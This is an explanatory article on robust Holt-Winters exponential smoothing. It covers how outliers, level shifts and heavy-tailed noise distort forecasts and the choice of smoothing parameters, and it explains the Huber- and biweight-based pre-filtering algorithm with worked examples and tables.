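# Robust exponential smoothing: filtering outliers and heavy-tailed noise out of Holt-Winters forecasts, and how the filter fails

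## What does exponential smoothing compute, and what kinds of bad data does it meet?

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a time series, such as a shop's monthly sales. These methods keep a running estimate of the series' current level and correct it a little whenever a new value arrives. The version with a trend and a seasonal pattern is called Holt-Winters. Many companies use it to forecast short-term demand because it is simple, needs little stored data and is easy to automate (Goodwin 2010, *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*).

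Exponential smoothing is vulnerable to bad data because every new value goes straight into the estimate, even one with a misplaced decimal point or the sales figure from the week of a strike. Robust exponential smoothing limits how far one such value can move the forecasts. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, proposed a version that replaces a surprising value with a more plausible one and then runs the ordinary method on the result. Crevits and Croux, in *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, later extended it to a wider class of methods and released an R package.

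Robert G. Brown devised exponential smoothing to track submarines while working as an analyst for the US Navy in the Second World War. Charles C. Holt independently developed methods for trends and seasonal data in the 1950s. Peter Winters tested Holt's methods on real data in 1960, and the name Holt-Winters dates from then, according to Gardner's *Exponential smoothing* (2006).

### A single running level

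Simple exponential smoothing suits a series with no trend and no season, only a mean that wanders slowly. It has one equation:

$$l_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\, l_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $l_t$ is the level after that observation, and $\alpha$ is a smoothing parameter between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future period is the latest level. The level hardly moves when $\alpha$ is near 0 and equals the last observation when $\alpha = 1$.

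The same equation has a second form, which is easier to reason with. Let $r_t$ be the one-step forecast error, the observation at time $t$ minus the forecast of it made at time $t-1$. In simple smoothing that forecast is $l_{t-1}$, so $r_t = y_t - l_{t-1}$, and rearranging gives

$$l_t = l_{t-1} + \alpha r_t$$

In this error-correction form, the new level is the old forecast plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the forecast error. The example uses $\alpha = 0.2$, a starting level of 50 and five made-up observations.

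| Time | Observation | Forecast | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 51 |
| 2 | 46 | 51 | −5 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 52 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 5 | 53 |

The forecast for time 6, and for every time after it, is 53.

The word "exponential" refers to how the weights on old data shrink. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself turns the level into a weighted average of the starting level and all past observations, with weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$ on the observation from $j$ periods ago. In the example, the fifth observation has weight 0.2, the fourth 0.16, the third 0.128, the second 0.102 and the first 0.082. The starting level has the remaining 0.328. Each observation's weight is 80% of the weight on the next observation, so an observation loses half its influence in about three periods. Its influence never disappears completely, but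 only the current level has to be stored.

### Trend and season

A flat line is a poor forecast for a growing series. Holt's method therefore adds a second running quantity, the trend $b_t$, which is the change in level that the forecaster expects per period. The level equation now starts from the old level plus the old trend:

$$l_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(l_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$

The trend equation averages the latest change in level with the previous trend, using its own smoothing parameter $\beta$:

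$$b_t = \beta(l_t - l_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\, b_{t-1}$$

The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $l_t + h b_t$. The one-step forecast was $l_{t-1} + b_{t-1}$, so the level equation becomes

$$l_t = l_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha r_t$$

It follows that the level has changed by $b_{t-1} + \alpha r_t$. Putting that into the trend equation leaves

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\beta r_t$$

The trend thus moves by a much smaller fraction of the error than the level does. But the forecast multiplies a change in trend by $h$, so a small mistake in the trend causes a forecast error that grows with the horizon. Crevits and Croux also treat the damped trend, in which the expected growth shrinks each period and long-range forecasts settle at a finite value.

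Winters' form adds a seasonal component $s_t$, one value for each season of the cycle: twelve for monthly data, with $m = 12$ the length of the cycle. In the additive version the seasonal value is an amount to add. The level equation first removes it from the observation, using the value from one cycle ago:

$$l_t = (1-\alpha)(l_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) + \alpha\,(y_t - s_{t-m})$$

The trend equation stays as it was. A third equation, with parameter $\gamma$, updates the seasonal value for the current month from whatever the level leaves unexplained:

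$$s_t = \gamma(y_t - l_t) + (1-\gamma)\, s_{t-m}$$

The forecast is $l_t + h b_t$ plus the latest seasonal value for the month in question. With $r_t = y_t - l_{t-1} - b_{t-1} - s_{t-m}$, the level and trend have the same error-correction forms as in Holt's method, and the seasonal component becomes

$$s_t = s_{t-m} + \gamma(1-\alpha)\, r_t$$

Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 2 and last January's seasonal value was −12. The forecast for this January is 90. If the observation is 100, the error is 10. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$, the new level is $102 + 2 = 104$, the new trend is $2 + 0.2 = 2.2$ and the new January value is $-12 + 0.8 = -11.2$.

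So the observation affects all three components only through the error $r_t$. This means a robust method needs to intervene in only one place, and it also makes missing observations easy to handle. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*, the documentation of a commercial statistics package, describes setting the error to zero and continuing when an observation is missing.

Authors write the seasonal equation in two ways, and the difference matters when copying parameter values. Gelper and colleagues, who write $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ for $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$, subtract the new level $l_t$, as above, so the seasonal component moves by $\gamma(1-\alpha) r_t$. Crevits and Croux subtract the previous step's forecast of the level, $l_{t-1} + b_{t-1}$, so it moves by $\gamma r_t$. The two versions are the same method with differently scaled parameters, as the textbook chapter *Holt-Winters’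 seasonal method* shows by substitution. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the seasonal component moves by 3% of the error in the first version and 10% in the second.

The seasonal values also drift away from their initial average of zero, because each period changes only one of them. Gardner reports a 1998 analysis by Lawton which found that this biases the level and the seasonal values, but that the biases cancel in the forecasts. A multiplicative version is used for series whose seasonal swings grow with the level. In Goodwin's example the level is 500, the trend 5 and the index for March 1.2, so a January forecast for March is $(500 + 10) \times 1.2 = 612$.

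### Starting values, parameters and measures of accuracy

The recursions need starting values. Simple smoothing usually starts from the average of the first few observations. Holt's method usually starts from a straight line fitted by least squares to a start-up period, which gives the first level and trend, and each season's average deviation from that line gives the seasonal values. Outliers easily distort averages and least-squares fits, so robust methods replace both. The weight left on the starting level after $n$ observations is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the starting level matters for longer when $\alpha$ is small. After twenty observations, the weight is about 1% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 36% at $\alpha = 0.05$.

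A forecaster can set the smoothing parameters by judgement, but the common practice is to run the recursions over the past data with many candidate values and keep those with the smallest mean squared forecast error (MSFE):

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2$$

In the five-point example the squared errors are 25, 25, 100, 0 and 25, so the MSFE at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 35. Repeating the calculation from the same starting level gives 38.8 at $\alpha = 0$, 35.9 at 0.1, 35.6 at 0.3, 40.7 at 0.5 and 78.2 at 1. A search in steps of 0.1 would select 0.2, but five observations are far too few to trust that result, and the curve is nearly flat around its minimum. The single error of 10 contributes 100 of the 175 in the sum of squared errors. Because the errors are squared, large ones have the most influence on which parameters are chosen, and this becomes a serious problem once some of them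 come from bad data.

Researchers also use the MSFE to compare methods, and there they compute it on observations held back from the fitting. It has the units of the data squared, so it cannot sensibly be averaged over a series in tonnes and a series in dollars. For that purpose Crevits and Croux use the symmetric percentage error:

$$100 \times \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{(y + \hat{y})/2}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. An observation of 60 against a forecast of 50 gives $10/55$, or 18.2%. "Symmetric" means that swapping forecast and observation leaves the result unchanged. It does not mean that forecasting too high and too low cost the same: if the observation is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%. For positive data the measure cannot exceed 200%, so it limits how much one disastrous forecast can count. Crevits and Croux report both its mean and its median over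 many series, and the median is almost indifferent to a handful of disasters.

### Outliers, shifts and heavy tails

Goodwin gives strikes, freak weather and sales promotions as examples of what causes unusual sales figures. For forecasting, the cause matters less than what the series does afterwards. In *A study of outliers in the exponential smoothing approach to forecasting*, Koehler, Snyder and colleagues (2012) add three types of disturbance to the statistical models behind exponential smoothing. An additive outlier changes one observation but not the underlying level. A level shift changes the level permanently. A transitory change moves the series and then fades.

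The rows below show each of these in the same quiet series, with a jump of 40 at time 4. The transitory change halves every period. The last two rows show an innovational outlier and heavy-tailed noise.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| Additive outlier | 50 | 51 | 49 | 90 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| Level shift | 50 | 51 | 49 | 90 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
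| Transitory change | 50 | 51 | 49 | 90 | 70 | 61 | 54 |
| Innovational outlier ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 50 | 51 | 49 | 90 | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 50 | 52 | 49 | 64 | 50 | 38 | 51 |

One formula covers the first three disturbances. Lecture notes from the University of North Carolina, following a 1993 paper by Chen and Liu, give the effect $k$ periods after the event as $\omega\delta^k$, where $\omega$ is the size of the jump and $\delta$ the rate of decay. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the additive outlier, $\delta = 1$ gives the level shift, and values in between give a transitory change.

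Simple smoothing assumes a model that Crevits and Croux write as $y_t = l_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ and $l_t = l_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. A fraction $\alpha$ of every shock stays in the level permanently, and the rest affects only that observation. An innovational outlier, also described in the UNC notes, is a very large shock of this kind. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a jump of 40 leaves the series 8 higher from then on, and the ordinary update is exactly right for it. To simulate additive outliers, Crevits and Croux add an extra term to the first equation only, so the observation jumps and the level does not. The ordinary update still moves the estimated level by $\alpha$ times the error, which is now a mistake.

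With heavy-tailed noise, by contrast, there is no event to find. Every observation comes from the same distribution, in which very large values are much more common than under the normal distribution. Gelper and colleagues use the example of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, where about one value in 300 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, against fewer than one in a million for normal noise. Cipra's *Robust exponential smoothing* (1992) already named both long-tailed distributions and outliers as reasons why the classical method may forecast badly. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a short series with two odd values fits either description.

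The additive outlier and the level shift look identical on the day they arrive. Up to time 4 their rows in the table are the same, 50, 51, 49 and 90, so any calculation on those numbers gives the same answer for both. In the formula, $\delta^0 = 1$ whatever the decay, so the forecast error on the first day is the jump plus ordinary noise in either case. Only outside knowledge, such as a calendar of promotions, could separate them at that point. The distinction matters because the level should stay near 50 after an outlier but move to 90 as fast as possible after a shift. The observation at time 5 helps a good deal, though a second high value could still be a second outlier, for instance when a promotion runs into the following month.

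## How does one outlier, a level shift or heavy-tailed noise spoil ordinary forecasts?

An outlier harms ordinary forecasts in two ways. Part of it stays in the level, trend and seasonal component after the series has returned to normal. It also distorts the past forecast errors used to choose the smoothing parameters, so the method can keep the wrong settings for years.

### What an outlier leaves behind

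The update equations are linear in the forecast error, so the effect of an outlier can be followed separately from the rest of the data. Suppose one observation is too high by $D$ and all later ones are normal. Simple smoothing raises the level by $\alpha D$, and each later step multiplies the remaining excess by $1-\alpha$. After $j$ further steps the level is too high by

$$\alpha D (1-\alpha)^j$$

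With $D = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.36$, the excess is 7.2 at first, then 4.6, 2.9 and 1.9. Over all later steps it sums to $D$ whatever $\alpha$ is, but a larger $\alpha$ concentrates it in fewer forecasts. The squares of the excess sum to $D^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 88 at $\alpha = 0.36$ and 21 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Holt's method also puts $\alpha\beta D$ into the trend, and the forecast multiplies that by the horizon. A forecast made right after the outlier, for $h$ periods ahead, is therefore too high by

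$$\alpha D (1 + h\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the one-step forecast is 9 too high and the five-step forecast is 16.2 too high. From eight steps ahead, the excess is larger than the outlier, and at twelve steps it is 28.8. The table shows how the excess changes as normal observations come in.

| Steps since the outlier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing, any horizon | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
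| Holt, one step ahead | 9.0 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Holt, five steps ahead | 16.2 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

Holt's forecasts end up too low because the correction overshoots. While the forecasts are too high, every normal observation produces a negative error, which lowers the trend a little. By the third step the trend is slightly below its proper value, and it keeps falling for a few more steps.

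In the seasonal version, the component for the outlier's own month rises by $\gamma(1-\alpha)D$, which is 1.28 with $\gamma = 0.1$. The method next uses that component a full cycle later, when the excess enters the forecast for the same month. Taken by itself, an excess in a seasonal component shrinks by $\gamma(1-\alpha) = 6.4\%$ per cycle, so with monthly data it takes about ten years to halve. The outlier also distorts the components of neighbouring months. The error of −9 in the month after the outlier lowers that month's component by 0.58.

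### Why the timing matters

The review *Forecasting* (2020) points out that outliers near the forecast origin, the time at which a forecast is made, can severely damage ARIMA forecasts, because an optimal forecast puts its largest weights on observations near the origin. ARIMA models forecast from weighted past observations and past errors. Simple smoothing is one of these models, ARIMA(0,1,1), so results about ARIMA forecasts apply to it.

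Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, worked out how much ignoring an additive outlier increases the mean squared forecast error. Part of the increase comes from the outlier carrying over into the forecast, and part comes from bias in the estimated coefficients. In the special cases he examined, the increase was rather small unless the outlier occurred near the forecast origin.

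This is consistent with the carry-over formula, in which an outlier of size $D$ that occurs $k$ steps before the forecast origin adds $\alpha^2 D^2(1-\alpha)^{2k}$ to the expected squared error of a simple smoothing forecast. With $D = 20$, $\alpha = 0.36$ and noise of variance 1, the increase is 52 when the outlier is the latest observation, 0.6 when it is five steps old and less than 0.01 when it is ten steps old. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the timing matters much less, because the increase is 1.0 when the outlier is the latest observation and 0.36 when it is ten steps old.

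Ledolter found that prediction intervals, the ranges within which a forecaster expects future values to fall, are quite sensitive to additive outliers, because an outlier inflates the estimated variance of the errors. The outlier's position in the series hardly matters. Suppose 100 observations have one-step errors with variance 1, and one outlier of 20 is added. The outlier's own squared error is 400 and the later errors it causes add 88, so the estimated variance rises from 1 to about 5.9. The intervals become 2.4 times as wide, even if the outlier is so old that the point forecast has recovered.

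An outlier near the forecast origin is also the hardest to deal with. Chen and Liu (1993) showed that statistical procedures may be unable to tell which type of outlier it is when few observations follow it. They proposed a lower threshold for detecting outliers near the origin, and saw the difficulty as a reason to combine statistical forecasts with judgement. Koehler and colleagues examined the effect of an outlier's location within exponential smoothing models, and found that an automatic procedure for identifying outliers improved forecasts on both simulated and real series.

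Gelper and colleagues used a real series, monthly sales of telephone extensions in an area of Canada, in which the outliers came at the worst time for forecasting. A price promotion produced a huge value in month 83 and spilled over into month 84, the month from which they made their forecasts.

### What a level shift does

After a lasting jump of $D$ in the level, the simple smoothing forecast is too low by $D$ at first and by $D(1-\alpha)^j$ after $j$ updates. With $D = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.36$, the errors are 20, 12.8, 8.2, 5.2 and 3.4. With $\alpha = 0.14$, the error is still 9.4 after five updates. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) found that untreated shifts make the point forecasts of ARIMA models considerably less accurate, and that the size of the effect depends on the type of model and the time since the shift.

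Holt's method also treats part of the jump as growth. In the same example with $\beta = 0.25$, the estimated trend is 3.2 per period too high two steps after the shift. The one-step forecast is almost right at that point but then overshoots by up to 5.6. The five-step forecast is 3.8 too low on the day of the shift and 16.3 too high four steps later. So a forecaster who looks only at the one-step errors may conclude that the method has adjusted while the longer forecasts are going wrong.

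A small $\alpha$ works better against outliers and a large one against level shifts, but simple smoothing has only one $\alpha$. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) illustrates this conflict with network traffic to a cloud server, recorded every five minutes. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the smoothed series followed the traffic closely, including the outliers. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it damped the outliers but lagged behind real changes in the traffic.

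### How bad data distort the smoothing parameters

An outlier of size $D$ adds about $D^2$ to the sum of squared errors that the parameter search minimises, almost regardless of $\alpha$. The forecast errors after the outlier add a further $D^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which grows with $\alpha$, so the minimum of the MSFE moves towards smaller $\alpha$.

Outliers lower the best value of $\alpha$. Suppose the level follows a random walk with step variance 0.2 and the observation noise has variance 1. The best $\alpha$ solves $\alpha^2 = q(1-\alpha)$, where $q$ is the step variance divided by the noise variance, so $q = 0.2$ gives 0.36. Suppose 20 is then added to or subtracted from a random 5% of the observations. Because smoothing is linear, the MSFE depends on the noise only through its variance, which rises to $1 + 0.05 \times 400 = 21$. The best $\alpha$ falls to 0.09, although the level moves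 as before.

The value 0.09 is the best constant for a method that has to absorb every outlier in full, because updating slowly is its only defence against them. But the method then follows real movements much too slowly.

Gelper and colleagues measured the same effect in simulations. They generated 1,000 series from a model with a slowly changing level and trend and normal noise with standard deviation 1. In two of their settings, they replaced an average of 5% of the noise terms with outliers drawn from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 20 for symmetric outliers and mean 20 and standard deviation 1 for one-sided outliers. They chose the parameters of classical Holt smoothing by minimising the MSFE, and those of robust Holt-Winters (RHW), their pre-filtering method, by using a criterion that limits the influence of the largest errors. The table gives the average parameters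 selected.

| Noise | Classical $\alpha$ | Classical $\beta$ | RHW $\alpha$ | RHW $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Symmetric outliers | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| One-sided outliers | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

One-sided outliers cut the classical estimate of $\alpha$ by more than half but hardly changed the robust estimate. They also bias the forecasts upwards. If 5% of the observations are 20 too high, the average observation is 1 too high, and so is the average forecast from any linear smoother whose weights add up to one. A lower $\alpha$ makes this error fluctuate less but does not reduce its average.

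The last row is not directly comparable with the others, as Gelper and colleagues note, because the best parameters for t-distributed noise are different even without any outliers. In the wandering-level example, t noise with three degrees of freedom has variance 3, which alone lowers the best $\alpha$ from 0.36 to 0.23, so only part of the fall to 0.15 can count as distortion.

On the telephone series, a search in steps of 0.1 selected $\alpha = 0.3$ for the classical method and 0.7 for RHW. This is only one series, but the difference is in the same direction as in the simulations.

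A level shift pushes the parameter the other way. Its squared errors add up to $D^2/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$, which falls as $\alpha$ rises.

One moderate shift can change which value of $\alpha$ the search selects. Consider 100 observations around a constant level with noise of variance 1, interrupted by one shift of 10. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the ordinary noise contributes about 111 to the sum of squared errors and the shift 278. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the figures are 143 and 119, so the larger value has the smaller total, 262 against 389. But if the level then stays put, the MSFE at $\alpha = 0.6$ is 29% higher than at $\alpha = 0.2$. For a series of this length, any shift larger than about 4.5 noise standard deviations gives 0.6 a smaller sum of squared errors than 0.2.

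The fit can be unstable even without a visible outlier or shift. In *Automatic robust estimation for exponential smoothing*, Barrow, Kourentzes and colleagues fitted the same linear trend model to quarterly emergency admissions at a UK hospital four times, adding one quarter of data each time, and got substantially different forecasts for the year ahead. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the parameters and to the sensitivity of the squared loss. Forecasters have long guarded against such results with rules of thumb that keep the smoothing parameters below 0.3 or 0.5. These limits reduce the damage from a shift in the fitting data but don't help when $\alpha$ is too small.

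### What smoothing can do against heavy tails

The effect of heavy-tailed noise on a forecast depends on how much of the noise remains in the level after averaging, which depends on how heavy the tails are.

Stable distributions make the calculation exact. They are the distributions whose shape survives addition: a weighted sum of independent stable variables is again stable, with the same index $a$ between 0 and 2. The index is 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the Cauchy distribution, and smaller values mean heavier tails. Below 2 the variance is infinite, so the spread has to be measured by a scale $c$ instead. For symmetric stable noise $e$ with scale $c$, the characteristic function, which determines the distribution completely, is

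$$E\left[e^{iue}\right] = \exp\left(-|cu|^a\right)$$

The noise in the level is a weighted sum of past noise terms with weights $w_j = \alpha(1-\alpha)^j$. The characteristic function of a sum of independent terms is the product of their characteristic functions, so the exponents add:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_j |c\, w_j u|^a\right) = \exp\left(-|c' u|^a\right), \qquad c' = c\left(\sum_j w_j^a\right)^{1/a}$$

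The sum is a geometric series, $\sum_j \alpha^a (1-\alpha)^{aj} = \alpha^a/(1-(1-\alpha)^a)$. The ratio of the noise scale after smoothing to the scale before it is therefore

$$\frac{c'}{c} = \frac{\alpha}{\left(1-(1-\alpha)^a\right)^{1/a}}$$

| Index $a$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
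| 1 (Cauchy) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With normal noise and $\alpha = 0.2$, smoothing removes two thirds of the noise. With heavier-tailed noise at $a = 1.5$, it removes a little over half. With Cauchy noise it removes none for any $\alpha$, because the weighted average of the whole history is exactly as noisy as the last observation alone. Reducing $\alpha$ also helps less as the tails get heavier. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 halves the noise in the normal case but cuts it by only about a fifth at $a = 1.2$.

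This is a general limit on recursions that correct an estimate by a fraction of a noisy error. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) studies such recursions over many steps and uses "heavy-tailed" only for noise of infinite variance. If the noise has infinite variance but a finite moment of order $p$, the error's moment of order $p$ after $k$ steps shrinks only like $1/k^{p-1}$. The plain average of stable noise shrinks in a matching way. Averaging 100 normal values reduces the noise scale to 10%, while averaging 100 stable values with $a = 1.5$ reduces it only to 22%.

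Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Gelper and colleagues use in their simulations, has lighter tails than the Cauchy. Its variance is finite, so the normal row of the table also gives the correct reduction in standard deviation, and smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ still removes two thirds of it.

Heavy-tailed noise still causes rare large errors in the level, nearly always because of a single huge observation. For these extreme errors, the scale formula with $a = 3$ gives a factor of 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.2$, so their tail is about a quarter as wide as the noise's but has the same heavy shape.

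Averaging is also wasteful for such data. The mean of $n$ values from this distribution has variance $3/n$, the median about $1.85/n$ and the best possible estimator about $1.5/n$ in large samples. A method that reacts less to large values could reach the same precision with about half the data.

Finally, the MSFE becomes unreliable for choosing the parameters. The squares of these noise terms have infinite variance, and their tails decay like those of a stable distribution with $a = 1.5$. Their average therefore converges slowly, at a rate set by that index, and a few large errors can determine the selected $\alpha$ even when the series is long.

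### Why a robust fitting criterion is not enough

An obvious remedy is to leave the recursions alone and choose the parameters with a criterion that ignores very large errors. Abrami, Aravkin and Kim (2017), in *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells*, argue that this cannot work, because an outlier does not stay in its own error. In simple smoothing with starting level $l_0$, the first three errors are

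$$r_1 = y_1 - l_0, \qquad r_2 = y_2 - l_0 - \alpha r_1, \qquad r_3 = y_3 - l_0 - \alpha r_1 - \alpha r_2$$

Each forecast error carries into all later ones. Their example has two observations, the first of them an outlier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the starting level is 50, the observations are 90 and 52, and the fitting criterion completely ignores the first error, which is 40. The second error is $2 - 40\alpha$, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.05$, so the fit selects that value. If the first observation had been 60, the second error would have been $2 - 10\alpha$ and the fit would have selected 0.2. The size of the outlier still determines $\alpha$, even though the criterion ignores the outlier's own error.

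In a longer series, one outlier adds several large errors to the criterion. With $D = 20$, $\alpha = 0.36$ and noise of standard deviation 1, the errors from the outlier onwards are 20, −7.2, −4.6 and −2.9 before noise, all more than two standard deviations from zero. A robust criterion can limit each of these, but a smaller $\alpha$ would still reduce the number of large errors, so the outlier still pulls $\alpha$ somewhat towards zero. Abrami and colleagues contrast this with autoregressive models, which forecast directly from a fixed number of recent observations, so an outlier stops affecting the forecasts after that number of steps.

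Their conclusion that robust statistics are "powerless" for models of this kind is too strong. An outlier's influence fades geometrically, so in a long series most errors are unaffected and a robust criterion can still make good use of them. Barrow and colleagues tested this by leaving the recursions unchanged and fitting smoothing models with the pseudo-Huber loss, which is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Over 3,321 real series, the average absolute error was about 1.4% lower than with the standard fit.

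That gain can come only from better parameters. Whatever the criterion, the level still takes in $\alpha D$ when the outlier arrives. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an outlier of 20 makes the next forecast 4 too high. Only $\alpha = 0$, which means no updating, would prevent this, so a remedy for the carry-over has to change the update itself. Shankar, Wilms and colleagues (2025) do this for a broader class of models in *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation*. For every observation they flag as an outlier, they set the multiplier on the forecast error, which plays the role of $\alpha$, to zero, so the update treats that observation as missing.

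## How does pre-filtering with a robust loss work?

Robust Holt-Winters (RHW) replaces surprising observations with more plausible ones before the ordinary updates use them. It uses Huber's loss to limit the forecast error and the biweight loss to estimate how large an error usually is.

### Loss functions and their pull

A loss function assigns a penalty to each size of error, and the best single number to fit to some data is the one with the smallest total penalty. With squared loss, the best fit to the observations 50, 51, 49, 50 and 90 is their mean, 58, which is not close to any of them.

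The slope of the loss explains this. Half the slope of the squared loss $x^2$ is $x$, so each observation pulls the summary towards itself with a force equal to its distance. At the mean, 58, the value 90 pulls upwards with force 32, and the other four pull downwards with forces 8, 7, 9 and 8, which add up to 32. This pull has no limit, so if someone typed 900 instead of 90, the mean would be 220.

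Exponential smoothing has the same weakness because it also rests on squared loss. As Gelper and colleagues point out, the level is the value $\theta$ that minimises a discounted sum of squares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} (1-\alpha)^{t-i}(y_i - \theta)^2$$

Peter Huber proposed a different loss in 1964. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$\rho_H(x) = \begin{cases} x^2 & |x| \le k \\ 2k|x| - k^2 & |x| > k \end{cases}$$

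Here $x$ is the error divided by a scale estimate, and $k$ is the clipping constant. Breheny, who writes the function this way in lecture notes on robust regression, calls it a compromise between squared and absolute loss. Half its slope is the Huber $\psi$-function:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} x & |x| \le k \\ k\,\text{sign}(x) & |x| > k \end{cases}$$

The pull therefore grows with the error until it reaches $k$, then stays at $k$. With a scale of 1 and $k = 2$, the Huber summary of the five observations is 50.5. The value 90 pulls on this summary with force 2, and a value of 900 in its place would pull with the same force.

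Tukey's biweight, also called the bisquare, flattens out completely:

$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} c_k\left(1 - \left(1 - (x/k)^2\right)^3\right) & |x| \le k \\ c_k & |x| > k \end{cases}$$

Beyond $k$ the biweight cost is constant, so the pull is zero. *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase* (Koller and Mächler, 2024) scales the pull to have slope 1 at the origin, which gives $x(1-(x/k)^2)^2$ for $|x| \le k$. The biweight summary of the five observations is 50, the same as if the 90 were missing.

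The table compares the three functions at $k = 2$, using the value $c_2 = 2.52$ that RHW needs.

| Error in scale units | Squared loss | Huber loss | Biweight loss | Squared pull | Huber pull | Biweight pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.52 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 2.52 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 2.52 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
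| 20 | 400 | 76 | 2.52 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

RHW uses the Huber pull and the biweight loss from this table. It does not use the biweight pull, which would reject large errors altogether.

### The algorithm, step by step

Before observation $t$ arrives, the method has the level, trend and seasonal values and a scale estimate $\hat\sigma_{t-1}$. The next section covers the starting values and the choice of $k$. The method processes each new observation in seven steps.

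1. Forecast the observation from the stored components: $\hat y_{t|t-1} = l_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + s_{t-m}$.
2. Compute the one-step forecast error, $r_t = y_t - \hat y_{t|t-1}$.
3. Update the scale estimate, using the biweight loss of the error measured in old scale units:

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \lambda_\sigma\, \rho\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}}\right)\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\lambda_\sigma)\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

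4. Divide the error by the new scale, which gives $r_t/\hat\sigma_t$.
5. Clip the result at $\pm k$ with the Huber $\psi$-function.
6. Convert back to the original units to get the cleaned observation:

$$y_t^* = \hat y_{t|t-1} + \hat\sigma_t\,\psi\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\hat\sigma_t}\right)$$

7. Run the ordinary level, trend and seasonal updates with $y_t^*$ in place of $y_t$.

Steps 4 to 6 leave the observation unchanged if it lies within $k\hat\sigma_t$ of the forecast and otherwise move it to the nearer edge of that range. Step 7 is equivalent to replacing $r_t$ with the cleaned error $r_t^* = y_t^* - \hat y_{t|t-1}$ in the error-correction forms, so a single clipping operation limits the outlier's effect on all three components. The next forecast uses only these components, so the raw outlier never enters it. The filter stores one more number than ordinary smoothing, the scale $\hat\sigma_t$.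 According to Croux, Gelper and Fried, it is equivalent to a particular robust Kalman filter, which a later section compares with other designs.

### How the scale estimate works

Whether an error of 10 is surprising depends on how large the errors usually are. Gelper and colleagues recommend estimating this with the recursion in step 3 because it can follow slow changes in the size of the noise. They also mention a simple option, the median absolute deviation of all past errors (the median distance of the errors from their own median), but it assumes that the noise stays equally large throughout the series.

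The recursion is easier to read as a multiplication of the old value:

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \hat\sigma_{t-1}^2\left[1 + \lambda_\sigma\left(\rho\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}}\right) - 1\right)\right]$$

The scale rises when the biweight loss is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. With $k = 2$, the loss equals 1 when the absolute error is about 0.79 times the scale. If the loss were $x^2$, the recursion would reduce to $\lambda_\sigma r_t^2 + (1-\lambda_\sigma)\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$, the usual running variance.

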